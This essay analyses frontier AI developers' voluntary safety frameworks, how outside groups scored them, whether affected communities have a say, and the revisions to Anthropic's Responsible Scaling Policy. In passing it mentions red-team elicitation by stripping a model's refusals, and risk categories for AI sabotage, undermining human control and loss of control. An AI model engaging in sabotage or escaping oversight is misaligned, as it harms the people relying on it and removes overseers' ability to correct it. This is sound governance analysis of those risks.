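# Industry self-regulation of frontier AI developers: what the safety standards cover, who writes them, and whether affected communities have a say

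## What industry self-regulation is and who counts as affected

Frontier AI developers are companies that train some of the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Any model they release could hurt people, for example by helping a novice make a pathogen or giving a distressed teenager dangerous advice. So far, the companies themselves have mostly decided how high the risk must be before they hold a model back, and whose injuries count.

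The decision usually takes the form of a safety framework, a published policy on how the company tests its models for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model that trigger stronger safeguards. For instance, once tests show that a model can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, the company screens requests more strictly or protects the model's files better. The frameworks mainly address catastrophic risk, meaning very large-scale harm such as mass deaths, but companies define it very differently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed versions in which xAI set the level at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction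 or cyberterrorism, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm started at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost.

Neither figure is a full risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company will accept, ideally stated as both a probability and a severity of harm. Probability matters because a one-in-ten chance of a thousand deaths has an expected death toll 100,000 times that of a one-in-a-million chance, even though the severity is the same. Older industries specify both. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is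 broadly acceptable. A capability threshold replaces both numbers with a measure of what the model can do, which is easier to test but only loosely related to how many people get hurt and how often.

This is partly because nobody can yet compute a credible failure rate per million conversations, so any figure a company published would be a guess. But a company can still explain how it set its risk tolerance and whom it consulted, and none of the twelve had done so. Stelling and colleagues gave nearly all of them 0% for seeking outside guidance or public input. Google DeepMind got 10% for mentioning relevant research and information from industry forums. The scores cover only published frameworks, so a company may have consulted people without saying so.

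### Why companies write their own rules

Self-regulation means that companies write rules for themselves, alone or together, without being legally required to. Its defenders give three main reasons for it. The first is that developers have technical knowledge that regulators and outsiders may lack. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that if a government tried to prescribe every safeguard, its rules could soon be obsolete.

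Self-regulation can also adapt faster than law, because a company can amend its own policy in an afternoon. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that major legislation takes years, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. It gives the example of some governments that tied their requirements to the computing power a developer spends on training a model. Developers then found ways to raise a model's abilities by using more computing power when it answers, which a limit on training does not cover.

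The last reason is that where no law exists, a voluntary rule is better than none. This argument was stronger two years ago. The European Union's AI Act now places duties on providers of the most capable models, and California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. Even in California, though, much of what the state enforces is commitments that the companies wrote themselves, and Stelling and colleagues add that it is not yet clear what would count as a violation.

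The expertise argument seems right about measurement, since engineers inside a company are probably the best people to estimate how often a safeguard fails. But knowing how the model works does not settle whether a given failure rate is acceptable to the parents of the children who use the product. The companies also create part of the knowledge gap themselves. They have legitimate reasons to keep training data and internal test results private, such as security and intellectual property, but Bengio and colleagues point out that withholding this information can also hide bad practice.

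The standard weakness of self-regulation is that the companies bound by a rule also write it. With another month of testing, a developer loses revenue and perhaps its lead over a rival, while the injuries that testing would have prevented fall largely on other people. Economists call this an externality, and it favors weaker rules even when everyone involved is sincere. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the labs design their commitments, define the risks, choose the evaluation criteria and revise the terms unilaterally.

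The usual remedy is external review, in which people outside the company assess its safety work. This helps when a company breaks its own rule but does much less when the rule is lax, because an auditor who checks compliance will correctly report that the company complied.

Critics can overstate the objection. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) cites research finding that several large technology firms had taken concrete steps to carry out their ethics commitments, and some firms have asked for government oversight of high-risk uses. But the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a study finding that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, the files needed to copy a model.

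### Three kinds of arrangement

The simplest form of self-regulation is a policy that a company writes for itself, such as a safety framework. The company can quickly strengthen or weaken it because it needs no one else's approval. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) observes that one developer's safeguards are less effective if other developers do not adopt comparable ones.

A pledge signed by several companies partly addresses that problem, because the signatories accept a common text and their peers can see if they ignore it. In the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, for example, President Trump and executives from six companies signed one page of commitments on internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*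 raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, could punish a company for breaking a public promise. A company that never signed has made no such promise, and *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the result as a minimum standard for willing companies only.

A self-regulatory organisation is a standing body, funded by an industry, that sets and may enforce rules for its members, sometimes under a government regulator. AI executives cite as their model FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version in July 2026, and OpenAI has since said it is working on one with Google and Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had wanted a federal agency that could block a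 release from its first day, a preference that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts with Hassabis's plan. Such an agency would be ordinary regulation. A self-regulatory organisation can have the power to fine or expel its members, but those members fund it, and whether anyone else has a say depends on how its founders write its constitution.

eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a cartel. Gomez wrote that the dispute over guardrails was about "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. His complaint is a competitor's, and letting more companies help write the guardrails would partly address it, but could still exclude everyone the models have hurt.

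### Who counts as affected

Risk management standards tend to define stakeholders broadly. ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard for AI, lists customers, suppliers, regulators, civil society groups, affected communities and society at large for organisations to consider. IEEE 7010, in its example of a self-driving car, includes pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates. Such lists help companies avoid overlooking anyone, but they are less useful for working out who has power, because they count both a supplier with a contract and an injured pedestrian as stakeholders.

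Affected communities, in the narrower sense, are identifiable groups that are harmed by AI systems, whether or not they use, build or buy them. Four such groups matter most here, and each has a different relationship with the developer.

- Children and teenagers who use chatbots are users, though often not paying ones, and they are poorly placed to judge what they are agreeing to.
- People depicted in sexual images made without their consent may never have opened the product. Bengio and colleagues use them as their example of a cost that falls outside the company's accounts, since the victims carry the psychological and social damage.
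- Residents near data centres live beside the buildings where developers train and run models. Noise, exhaust and demand for water or power can reach them however well the model behaves.
- Workers who label training data rate a model's answers or tag text and images so that it can learn from them. They help to make the product, often through a contractor, and some of them have to look at the worst material in it.

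Most of the harms these groups could suffer fall outside the usual safety framework. The frameworks Bengio and colleagues surveyed dealt mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour by AI models, though some developers considered other risks. A model could stay below every threshold for these risks and still leave all four groups worse off. Ziosi and colleagues argue more generally that capability tests are poorly suited to harms that a model's performance does not reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights. They also report disagreement about whether risk managers can translate such harms into thresholds, so neglect is not the only explanation for the omission.

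There is a serious argument against singling out particular groups as affected. If an engineered pandemic or an AI system beyond human control could kill people everywhere, then everyone is affected, nobody can name the victims in advance, and no group has a better claim than any other to a say in the standards. The premise has plenty of support within the industry. Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, wrote in September 2026 that AI "has the potential to kill us all", and Jacob Coxon, on leaving Anthropic, accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". Neither drew a conclusion about representation in the remarks eNCA reported, so that part of the argument is an inference from the scale of the danger.

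The inference holds for some decisions but works badly as a general rule. People who live next to a data centre have no special standing on how much help with virology a model should give, and it would be odd to give them a veto over it. But harms to teenagers or to people in faked sexual images fall on particular groups, even if AI also poses larger dangers. Even the catastrophes that companies define would mostly affect only part of humanity. A cyberterrorist attack on a power grid that killed two hundred people would meet xAI's criterion, and the people killed would come from particular communities.

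A defender of self-regulation could argue that limited safety staff should work on the largest risks first. That may be right, but it doesn't settle who should decide. If everyone is at risk, everyone has a claim to a say, which is hard to reconcile with leaving the decision to a few companies. US Senator Bernie Sanders starts from the same concern for the future of humanity and concludes that the world needs binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards.

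### A scale of involvement

Companies often say that they have "engaged" or "listened to" the people their products affect, which can mean anything from sending them a newsletter to giving them a veto. American city planners faced the same ambiguity in the 1960s, when federal anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes promised poor residents a part in decisions. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (1969) is the best-known attempt to resolve it. Arnstein, who had been chief adviser on citizen participation for one of those programmes, Model Cities, defined participation as citizen power.

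Arnstein's ladder has eight rungs. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials manage people while claiming to involve them. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are what Arnstein calls tokenism, because residents may speak or advise but officials keep the right to decide. Residents first gain real power at partnership, where they negotiate and share decisions with officials, and they gain more at delegated power and then citizen control.

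A shorter scale of five steps suits companies better. It leaves out manipulation and therapy, because they depend on motives that outsiders can rarely establish, and citizen control, because it has no obvious counterpart in a firm that answers to its owners. Suppose a company plans a chatbot for thirteen- to seventeen-year-olds and needs a rule on when the chatbot should alert a parent after a user mentions self-harm.

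1. Informed. The company posts its rule online and sends it to schools. Teenagers can read it and have nowhere to send a reply.
2. Consulted. The company surveys 2,000 teenagers, and most want the chatbot to warn them before it contacts anyone. The company may follow that view or ignore it. This is public consultation: an exercise that asks members of the public or a chosen group for views, while the company keeps the decision.
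3. Holding a seat. Two seventeen-year-olds join the panel that advises on the rule. They see the drafts and argue in the meetings, and then managers decide.
4. Holding a vote. Teenagers cast four of the nine votes on a committee, and the company has bound itself in advance to adopt whatever the committee passes.
5. Able to block or enforce. The company cannot launch until an independent youth organisation accepts the rule. If the chatbot later breaks it, the organisation can go to an arbitrator who has the power to order the feature off.

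If the company picks a board's community members, giving them a vote adds little to giving them a seat. Arnstein classed a few hand-picked poor residents on a public board as placation, because the traditional elite could outvote them. Residents in Philadelphia were also a minority, with five of eleven seats, but their own organisation had chosen to fight for them. It also had more than $20,000 a month to pay its own organisers and planners, and the city agency could not send a plan to the council until it had settled any differences with the residents. Money for independent advice would matter at least as much in AI, where a youth panel without its own expert has to rely on the company's account of what the tests found.

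Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder is a simplification. Real programmes might need 150 rungs, and neither the powerful nor the powerless are a uniform group. The teenagers in the example may want privacy while their parents want a phone call at once, so a seat for one group does not give the other a say.

The step alone does not determine how good the result is. In Denver, consultation, which is step two, changed a plan. Planners had assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the planners dropped the classes and agreed to create credit institutions in the neighbourhood. Elsewhere in the Model Cities programme, residents attended up to five meetings a week without knowing that they could refuse help from city technicians they distrusted.

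## The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks of twelve companies

Most of today's safety frameworks follow from a promise that companies made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Many of them had already made the White House a promise that covered more kinds of harm but was worded more loosely.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed eight voluntary commitments at the Biden administration's request. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share what they learned about risks with governments and each other, guard their model weights, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and could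 not do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The commitment on societal risk mentioned bias, privacy and the protection of children.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether 16 companies had kept the eight commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. Two team members separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

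The sixteen companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), Amazon and Meta (67% each), IBM (53%), Nvidia and Salesforce (50% each), Cohere (43%), Adobe, Palantir, Inflection, Stability AI and Scale AI (37% each), and Apple (13%). The weakest area was protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. The 92% average for labelling AI-generated content is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight that make them averaged 84%.

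A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. A company might protect its model weights very well without publishing how. A point can also overstate what a company does. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two American child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, whatever else the company was doing, because the commitment was too vague to support a stricter test. The indicator is therefore very weak evidence of whether children were safer.

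Every company failed only one of the 30 indicators, which was supporting initiatives that help citizens understand what the technology can do, its limits and how it affects them. This is a modest duty that requires much less than asking citizens for their views. The White House also had not set up a way to monitor compliance, and the scores cannot show whether the pledge changed what any company did.

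### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies initially signed the Seoul commitments, including developers from South Korea, China, France and the United Arab Emirates as well as the big American ones. The central promise in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in the AI policy archive AGORA, is to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The companies also repeated most of the 2023 list in a single paragraph. They kept research on societal risks but dropped the references to children, privacy and bias.

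Under paragraph II, each company sets thresholds at which the risk from a model would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it. The company should seek input from "trusted actors" and explain how it arrived at the thresholds. The only trusted actors the text identifies are home governments, meaning those of the countries where the companies have their headquarters, and it calls for their input only "as appropriate". A company may also consult a patients' group or a teachers' union, but it chooses whom to trust, so a group that has fallen out with it over a past injury is unlikely to qualify. Home governments are also an imperfect stand-in for the people at risk, who may live in other countries. An American developer's consultation with the US government does little for patients in Nairobi if a cyberattack shuts down their hospital.

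In Paragraph IV, the strongest promise, companies commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risk below their thresholds. On paper, this constraint is much firmer than anything in the 2023 text. Its force depends on each company's own judgement, because the company both sets the threshold and assesses whether the remaining risk falls below it.

In paragraph VIII, companies also undertake to explain "how, if at all" governments, civil society, academics and the public are involved in assessing risks and in judging whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. A company could comply by stating in one sentence that it involves none of them. I think the paragraph still has some value, because a plain admission would let outsiders compare companies. But Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks that followed don't explain how the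 companies set their risk tolerance, which also appears to fall short of paragraph II.

Twelve companies published frameworks. Six other signatories (01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had not done so when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment, and they faced no penalty.

### How a framework works

A safety framework is a chain of if-then rules. Meta's, for example, starts with a risk domain, such as cyberattacks, and describes outcomes within it that Meta wants to prevent. One is a model that breaks into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help, perhaps to steal secrets or demand a ransom, and does so for much less than criminals now charge.

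Next, the company needs a threshold on something it can measure before release, which risk managers call a key risk indicator. For the network attack, Meta looks at whether the model can reliably solve complex capture-the-flag challenges (hacking exercises with a hidden target) at a professional level.

Testers then have to draw out as much capability from the model as a determined attacker could, for instance by giving it extra training on hacking or removing its tendency to refuse, because a weak test makes a dangerous model look safe. They also have to repeat the tests, since users keep finding new tools and tricks that make an old model more capable. Seven of the twelve companies commit to little or nothing on how often they will retest.

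A model that crosses the threshold needs stronger safeguards. Some protect the weights from theft, while others use filters, monitoring or restricted access to limit what customers can do with the model. If the worry is that the model might act against its developer's wishes, the company needs evidence that it won't or can't. Ideally, each safeguard has its own measurable target, for example that fewer than 1% of attempts to trick the model into helping succeed. No company has published such a target for its filters.

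Last comes the decision to release the model, restrict it, wait or stop. Executives usually have the final word.

The tests and safeguards are mostly engineering, and a parent or a hospital patient would probably have little to add to them. They could contribute more to the choice of risk domains and the height of the thresholds, which determine whose injuries the tests and safeguards are meant to prevent. Nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four domains, drawn from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. Most don't explain why they left other risks out. Meta and OpenAI do publish criteria for including a risk, one of which is that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Many of the harms that affect teenagers or data workers build up slowly and would be unlikely to meet that criterion.

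### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's framework was the only one of the twelve in which Stelling and colleagues found all four domains they were looking for, including manipulation, which is probably the closest to something an ordinary user might experience. But the company says its thresholds mark a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase, so a reader can't tell how many people a model would have to manipulate, or how badly, before the company responded.

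The framework also lost detail between versions 2.0 and 3.0. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind gave a benchmark for AI that speeds up AI research, such as doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 refers only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so someone who wants to object to a release cannot learn from the current text which body to write to. It added a provision allowing it to weigh a model's extra risk against what competitors are already doing. There may be good reasons for each change, and a company can simplify a public document while tightening its internal rules, but Google DeepMind published no explanation that would let readers judge.

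Meta describes the outcomes it wants to avoid more concretely than any other company in the assessment. One is widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams, whose victims would be ordinary people and small firms. Meta develops its scenarios with experts, including some from outside the company "where relevant", and commits to stopping development if it can't reduce a critical risk. Stelling and colleagues describe no role for scam victims or their representatives.

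Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" the scenario. Suppose a rival's free model can already run convincing romance scams. Meta's model then wouldn't cross the threshold, even if many more people lost their savings. Meta could reasonably answer that holding its own model back would achieve little when criminals can download the other one. But the harm to victims is the same whichever model is used, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have comparable clauses. If every company measures its risk against the others, one company's lapse loosens the standard for all of them.

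### Scoring the twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, first published their assessment in December 2025. They applied 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them (including how much risk it accepts), how it treats them with safeguards, and how it governs the whole process. They scored each criterion from 0%, if the framework does not mention the practice, to 100%, with firm commitments scoring higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

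| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
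| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best practices combined | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

The bottom row shows the score of an imaginary company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their rivals. The gap is widest in governance, perhaps because boards and auditors can take their methods from banking. In risk analysis, where the methods may not exist yet, even the imaginary company scores only 39%.

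Some of the weakest results concern people outside the company. No company committed to letting external evaluators report their findings without interference. None scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk it had not listed before release, where complaints from affected people might have been useful. Nearly every company also scored zero on seeking outside or public input into risk tolerance.

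A company that wanted a better score would have little reason to start with public consultation or guidance from regulators, which makes up half of an item on how the company sets its risk tolerance. That item is worth 20% of the risk-tolerance score, so consultation is worth 10%. Risk tolerance is 35% of the analysis group, which is a quarter of the total. Consultation therefore accounts for 0.10 × 0.35 × 0.25, or about 0.9%, of the overall score.

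No company is near that position. The best risk-tolerance score is Meta's 22%, and a company could gain far more by stating its tolerance as a number than by consulting the public. The scoring weights also reflect a judgment about what matters for managing risk effectively, and good security does more to prevent theft than public consultation does. Still, even the most detailed scorecard of these frameworks gives almost no weight to the public's view of acceptable risk.

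The scores have other limits. They grade documents, so a careless company with a good drafting team may outscore a careful one that publishes little. The criteria mostly test whether a process is present, so a company can earn points for a threshold that is far too high. The scoring also involves judgement, and Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, to write its framework, which came third. A company advised by the people who designed the criteria would probably meet more of them even without favouritism, but I would put less weight on G42's rank than on the others. The assessment also predates the version of its policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026.

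### Specialists or the public

The lack of public input may not be a failing, because there is a decent case for leaving thresholds to specialists. Airline passengers, for example, never voted on how often a wing may fail. Whether a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone making a pathogen is a question about laboratory work that most people can't answer, and explaining it to them in enough detail could help someone trying to make one. People also find very small probabilities hard to think about, and their answers to a survey might change after a frightening news story.

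The usual reply is that acceptable risk is a value judgement. Suppose the specialists all agree that releasing a certain model creates a one in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a thousand people, or an expected 0.1 deaths a year. Suppose they also agree that the model will speed up medical research enough to save several lives a year. On a simple count of lives, the company should release it. But the people who might die in the attack are mostly not the people the research would cure, some people think one disaster is worse than the same number of separate deaths, and the company collects the revenue in either case. More virology research won't settle how to weigh these considerations. The company can't avoid the question by declining to state a risk tolerance, because its choice of safeguards already implies one, as Stelling and colleagues point out. Airline passengers didn't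 vote on their risk limit, but a public regulator set it, not the aircraft manufacturers.

A defender of the specialists could object that everyone in the example agreed on the probabilities, whereas there is no such agreement about frontier AI. They could argue that when the evidence is this thin, deciding what to worry about itself requires expertise.

I find this less convincing than it sounds, because the companies' own specialists disagree with each other. Cohere leaves radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI out of its framework on the grounds that research on them is immature. Google DeepMind has draft thresholds for models that might undermine human control, though it acknowledges that they are exploratory. Both companies have access to the same literature, but they differ partly on whether, when the evidence is weak, people should bear an unproven risk or the company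 should bear the cost of a precaution that may turn out to be unnecessary. The people who would be harmed by a mistake have a reasonable claim to be asked.

The better objection to consultation is practical. If a citizens' panel settled on a one in a million chance of a thousand deaths a year as its limit, it could not tell whether a company had complied, because no company can currently show that its thresholds and safeguards keep the risk below any such figure. The panel might even lend respectability to a meaningless number. This objection seems right to me for numerical tolerances, at least for now. It is a much weaker argument against asking people which harms a framework should cover or which kinds of outcome they would find intolerable, since neither question needs a probability. A panel of bank customers could have discussed Meta's scam scenario perfectly well, for example.

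### Newer scorecards

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute is an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek did worse than in the previous edition, in winter 2025, and Meta did better.

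Anthropic got a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The index grades current harms separately, and a company with a better framework grade doesn't always do better on current harms. Meta got a D- there, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, neither of which has published a framework, both got a C-. The Future of Life Institute attributes the two Chinese companies' grades largely to regulation in China rather than to their own leadership on safety. One comparison among so few companies proves little, but it is a reason not to take a good framework as evidence that a company treats its current users well.

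The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached certain red lines, in some cases by making the pause depend on what competitors do. This bears directly on paragraph IV of the Seoul text. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the report to suggest that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The signatories reserved the right in Seoul to change their approach if they published their reasons, and Anthropic explained its change at length. But the companies weakened their promises to stop as stopping became expensive, which is when such promises are most valuable to outsiders.

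The institute also credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company, and Meta with describing in more detail how it identifies threats. Meta has also added provisions on loss of control, which the version scored by Stelling and colleagues lacked. The two assessments largely agree on the weak points. The institute wants measurable thresholds from both companies and an audit mechanism for Meta's framework, and its reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' consent.

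The index has its own limits. The reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator, and their individual grades are confidential. Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, told the news agency AFP that the method did not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek had not answered the institute's survey. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI regulation. An advocate for young people therefore has some part in grading the companies' rules, but no part in writing them.

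### State laws on frameworks

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers the risks of models they use only internally. New York's RAISE Act also relies on developers publishing their safety plans and reporting incidents. Neither law requires a company to consult the public before it sets a threshold. The laws let residents read the rules, which is only the first step on the five-step scale.

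Illinois has focused on audits. An audit can give residents better information about whether a company did what it said it would, but not a say in the rules. That information is still useful because so little can be verified at present.

Congress may go further. On 4 December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious federal proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, give the government power to block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before each release, so officials would have to decide how much risk was too much. American agencies normally have to invite public comments before they make binding rules, so a law like these could bring in public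 consultation through the regulator, even if no company held its own.

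## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and the policy has outscored rivals' frameworks in both of the assessments above. For more than two years it was based on one promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. In November it told investors that it had reached the policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which is already a serious test of the weaker rules.

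### Nine versions

The policy's first version set out AI Safety Levels, numbered sets of controls listed in advance. A more dangerous model needed a higher level. Later versions rely less on lists and more on judgement, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
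| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | New capability thresholds; full tests every six months instead of every three; a general case for safety in place of fixed tests |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; two separate thresholds for automated AI research |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No more unilateral commitment to pause; new Risk Reports and Safety Roadmap |
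| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research; a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | New powers over external review for the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised threshold for automated research; public notice of redactions; fewer staff see unredacted reports |

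Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic (2026) says the delay produced better tests, and version 2.0 of the policy doubled the interval to six months. The explanation is plausible, because rushed tests can miss a model's capabilities and Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself. Still, a deadline doesn't constrain a company much if the company can change it.

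Outside readers have prompted Anthropic to change the policy's wording at least once. Some pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" in version 3.0 could mean either that models improve twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done. Version 3.1 clarifies that it means models improving twice as fast. Anthropic doesn't identify the readers and calls the change minor.

Version 3.4 still appears to be in force in December 2026. In November, Anthropic was considering another update to preserve human control over the development of its models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.

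### The end of the unilateral pause

Since version 3.0, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy covers four dangers: models that help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, models that can replace the rare specialists needed to design new ones, AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and automated research that speeds up progress in fields such as weapons or AI itself.

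For automated research, the industry recommendation is that a developer should make a strong argument that its models won't significantly help anyone cause a catastrophe, including thieves backed by a major state and malicious insiders with full access. Anthropic's own plan at the same threshold is to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, test how Claude behaves, and improve its attempts to break its own safeguards. The company could do all of this and still be unable to make the argument, which would have been a reason to stop under the old policy.

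Anthropic says it made the change because the total danger depends on every developer. If one careful company pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

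This seems right as a description of what could happen, but it justifies carrying on only if Anthropic's presence at the frontier improves safety enough to outweigh the acceleration it causes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that it does, because rivals copy responsible practices once they see those practices attracting recruits to Anthropic. Amodei also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". Most developers probably believe they are more careful than their rivals, and any that do could use the same argument.

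Anthropic kept some commitments that depend on what its competitors do. It will delay development if it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold and it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay development if every rival with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker.

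If Anthropic is level with two rivals, one careful and one reckless, neither condition is met, so it has promised no delay. By Anthropic's own argument, stopping alone would do the least good in this case, but the public also has the most to fear from a close race with a reckless competitor. Anthropic could have kept the pause as its default and made an exception for this case, which would have required it to show that the exception applied. Instead, the default is to continue, although the company must explain itself in a Risk Report if its justification rests partly on what rivals are doing.

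An assessment by the research institute GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had also found weaker pause pledges at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, though that doesn't show that any of them was following Anthropic.

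Anthropic has since slowed down without a rule requiring it to. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that on 30 November the company announced it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This is evidence that Anthropic is willing to make some sacrifice, but it is a much smaller commitment than a pause until safeguards are adequate, since nobody knows how long that would take.

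### Which harms the policy covers

The policy covers only catastrophic risks, by which Anthropic means the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It sets no minimum number of deaths. The attack in the earlier example, which killed two hundred people by disabling a power grid, would meet xAI's criterion but might well fall outside Anthropic's.

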